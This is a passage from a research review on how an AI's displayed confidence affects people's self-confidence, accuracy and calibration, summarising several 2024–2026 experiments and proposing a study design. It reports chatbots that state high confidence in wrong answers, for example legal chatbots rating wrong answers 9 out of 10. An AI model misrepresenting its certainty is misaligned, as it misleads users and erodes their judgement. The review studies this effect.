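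For every participant, the AI was right on 32 of its 40 predictions and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%. The researchers varied whether participants got outcome feedback and whether the AI acted as an adviser, an equal partner or the decision-maker.

The researchers measured the gap between each person's average self-confidence and the AI's average confidence. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much this gap shrank compared with the first stage.

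| | While working with the AI | Alone again afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Without outcome feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| With outcome feedback | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) |

Feedback made a statistically significant but small difference (p = .024, partial η² = 0.014). The AI's role made no detectable difference, so people's self-confidence shifted even when they only watched the AI decide.

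Participants were correct about 64% of the time in all three stages, so the shift made calibration worse for most of them. When they first worked alone, more accurate people were slightly more confident (r = .17). This relationship disappeared in the second stage (r = .06) and did not return in the third (r = .03).

The experiment doesn't establish that the displayed figure caused the shift, because it had no group that worked alone throughout and no group whose AI displayed a different confidence level. During the second stage, nine in ten participants were less confident than the AI, so anything that made people more confident, such as getting used to the task, would have narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues point out that accuracy didn't improve and that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less so. But practice can raise confidence without improving accuracy, and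 people whose first ratings are unusually high, partly by chance, tend to give lower ones later anyway.

The AI's displayed confidence was also nearly identical to its accuracy. Participants may have copied the displayed figure or judged themselves against how well the AI performed. Researchers could test whether the figure itself matters by giving some people an AI that displays 60% confidence and others an equally accurate AI that displays 95%.

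An AI's displayed confidence doesn't always fall when its accuracy does. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested chatbots on legal cases and asked them to rate their confidence out of 10. They were less accurate on cases under modern statutes, yet their average confidence was still between 8.8 and 9.4. Meta AI was wrong with a confidence of at least 9 on 32% of all cases, Perplexity AI on 15% and ChatGPT on 7%. If users adopt the confidence a chatbot displays, their self-confidence could stay high while the chatbot's answers get worse.

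### Learning to correct for an overconfident AI

People can learn to discount an AI's displayed confidence if they find out when the AI is wrong. In an experiment by Li and Steyvers, 200 people watched moving dots, saw an AI's answer about which colour was more common, and judged whether the AI was right. They got feedback on each of the 50 trials. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's displayed confidence was the only useful clue.

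The AI was right half the time in all four groups, and the researchers varied only what its confidence meant.

| The AI's displayed confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Within 50 trials, people learned to allow for confidence that was too high or too low about as well as they learned to use the standard version. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn to use. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of the people given reversed confidence were right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% of people in the other groups.

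This is encouraging for systems with a steady bias, but the relationship between confidence and accuracy never changed during the session. If an AI gets worse but displays the same confidence as before, its users have to notice that what they learned no longer applies. The displayed confidence was also unusually informative, since someone who used it perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. The experiment provides no evidence about self-confidence, because the researchers didn't measure it and participants had no useful judgement of their own about the dots.

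### Confident answers from an AI that is usually wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model chosen because it got almost all of these questions wrong. The experiments varied whether people had access to the AI, and three also varied whether money was at stake. None varied how accurate the AI was.

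Across the groups with no money at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with it answered 9.2% correctly. People with the AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones.

Only one of the five experiments, with 812 people, measured confidence. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it, while accuracy was 28% without the AI and 10% with it. Declined questions could explain part of the difference in confidence, since people without the AI declined to answer 17% of the questions and people with it declined 1%. But even if people without the AI rated their confidence at zero on every question they declined, their average on the questions they answered would have been only about 36.

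Participants answered the question "How confident are you about your answer?", so these ratings measure confidence in the answer rather than in their own ability. Someone who has never seen a film can be confident in an answer about it because they trust the AI. That person trusts the AI too much but may accurately judge how little they know about films.

A small financial incentive made people with the AI more careful but didn't significantly change their confidence. When they gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 without the incentive. They got 17% right instead of 10%, and their average confidence was 73.5. Among people without the AI, the same incentive raised average confidence from 29.6 to 37.7.

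These results probably don't represent the best AI systems available in 2026. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Since no group had an accurate AI, the experiments can't show whether one would have made people more confident.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied the accuracy of an AI by secretly making some of its answers wrong. Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked on reasoning puzzles with access to it. According to Marcoccia and colleagues' summary, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. Access to an AI can therefore raise confidence whether or not the AI helps, so comparing people with and without an AI can't replace comparing people who use good and bad AI.

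### Confidence in an aided answer and in unaided skill

Suppose someone can solve 10 of 20 logic problems alone and copies the answers of a chatbot that solves 14. They should expect to get 14 right with the chatbot and 10 without it. Being 70% sure of an aided answer is therefore well calibrated and doesn't show whether they overrate themselves. They overrate themselves only if they come to believe they could solve 14 problems alone. Under the confidence-versus-trust rule, that mistake would lead them to ignore a chatbot that solves 12.

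Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked people to estimate their scores with and without a chatbot. In the first study, 246 people solved 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and had to consult it at least once per problem. The researchers did not vary the model's accuracy or displayed confidence.

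| Average number right out of 20 | Estimate beforehand | Estimate afterwards | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant with ChatGPT | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Participant without ChatGPT | 11.6 | 11.6 | 9.5 (other people) |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |

People who worked with ChatGPT overestimated their aided score by 3.5 points, but their estimates of how well they could do without it didn't change. This fits the own-skill prediction, although some people may have remembered and repeated their earlier answer. The actual unaided score comes from 3,543 people in a 2021 study, so it can't show whether these participants overestimated their unaided performance.

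Participants overestimated ChatGPT's score by about 4 points, which may explain much of their error in estimating their own aided scores. In the final questionnaire, 59% described in their own words relying heavily on ChatGPT's answers, often by copying and pasting the problems. Anyone who relied on its answers this way and overestimated its score would overestimate their own aided score by the same amount. The average estimate for ChatGPT is slightly unreliable, because the estimates vary so much that some people must have entered numbers above 20. But the average was also about 18 in the two performance groups whose estimates show no sign of this.

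The first study's comparison with participants from 2021 also made AI look worse for self-assessment than it probably was. People with ChatGPT overestimated themselves more than the 2021 participants had. The second study, with 452 people, included a newly recruited group without AI and offered everyone a bonus for accurate estimates. People with ChatGPT estimated 17.1 and scored 13.3, while people without it estimated 13.6 and scored 9.7. ChatGPT raised estimates and scores by about the same amount, so both groups overestimated themselves by almost 4 points.

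ChatGPT also did not make people noticeably worse at recognising their mistakes. On average, they were more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% of the time without it, where guessing would give 50%. People with ChatGPT were more confident in both their right and their wrong answers.

The size of the overestimate depends on the model. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that a language model has now answered every question on the test correctly. Someone who copied that model's answers and estimated a score of 17 out of 20 would underestimate their score.

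The income-prediction experiment shows the same distinction within single decisions. Among the 90 people who had the AI as an adviser, average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 points for their first answers and by 3.0 points for their final answers, which they gave after seeing its advice. A researcher who recorded only the final ratings would have greatly overstated how closely people's confidence in their own judgement matched the AI's.

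Some evidence suggests that people can also misjudge their unaided skill after using AI. According to AI Spectrum India's *MIT study finds AI fact checking tools may weaken users ability*, some participants in a study of AI fact-checking believed they had become better at detecting misinformation when they had become worse. However, some people will misjudge the direction of a change in their skill in almost any study, so the important question is whether this happens more often with AI than without it.

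### What a test of a changing chatbot would need

None of these studies followed people's belief in their own ability while an AI's accuracy rose or fell.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What people's confidence ratings concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and colleagues, second experiment | Presence of advice | Planning a particular event |
| Li and colleagues | Feedback and the AI's role | Their own answers, and final answers with an adviser |
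| Li and Steyvers | Meaning of the AI's displayed confidence | Not measured |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Presence of advice, and money at stake | Each answer |
| Shaw and Nave | Accuracy of the AI's answers | Confidence while using the AI |
| Fernandes and colleagues, second study | Presence of ChatGPT | Each answer, and total scores |

A direct test would have to vary accuracy and displayed confidence separately. Researchers could give one group a chatbot that improves from 60% to 90% accuracy, another a chatbot that declines from 90% to 60%, and a third a chatbot that stays at 75%. The displayed confidence would follow accuracy for half of each changing group and stay at 75% for everyone else. If people adopt the chatbot's displayed confidence, their self-confidence should change mainly when the display changes. If they judge themselves by their results, it should change with accuracy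 whether or not the display changes.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a simulated assistant that similarly separates displayed confidence from accuracy. The program first draws a displayed confidence between 50% and 95%, then determines whether the answer will be right. In the calibrated version, an answer displayed with 80% confidence has an 80% chance of being right. In the overconfident version, that chance is about 70% on average. Over many questions, both versions display an average confidence of 72.5%, but the overconfident one is right 65% of the time.

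The researchers would also need to write or save the chatbot's answers in advance. When Marcoccia and colleagues used a live model in their first experiment, it failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so they switched to saved answers. Preparing the answers would let the researchers match right and wrong ones for length and fluency, and spread the errors over easy and hard questions. If the errors fell mostly on hard questions, people might lose confidence because the questions had become harder.

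Participants would need to answer enough questions to notice the change in the chatbot's accuracy. A fall from 90% to 60% adds an average of 12 errors in a block of 40 questions, but less than one in a block of two. All participants should see the chatbot's answers during these blocks so that nobody misses the change. Giving a random half of them outcome feedback would show whether it protects their self-confidence.

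Before and after the chatbot's reliability changes, participants should estimate how many of the next 20 questions they would get right with the chatbot and how many without it, and then answer 20 questions alone. Comparing their estimates for working alone with their actual scores would show whether any change in self-confidence was justified. Letting them choose whether to use the chatbot for a final block of questions could also show whether a change in self-confidence affected their reliance on it.
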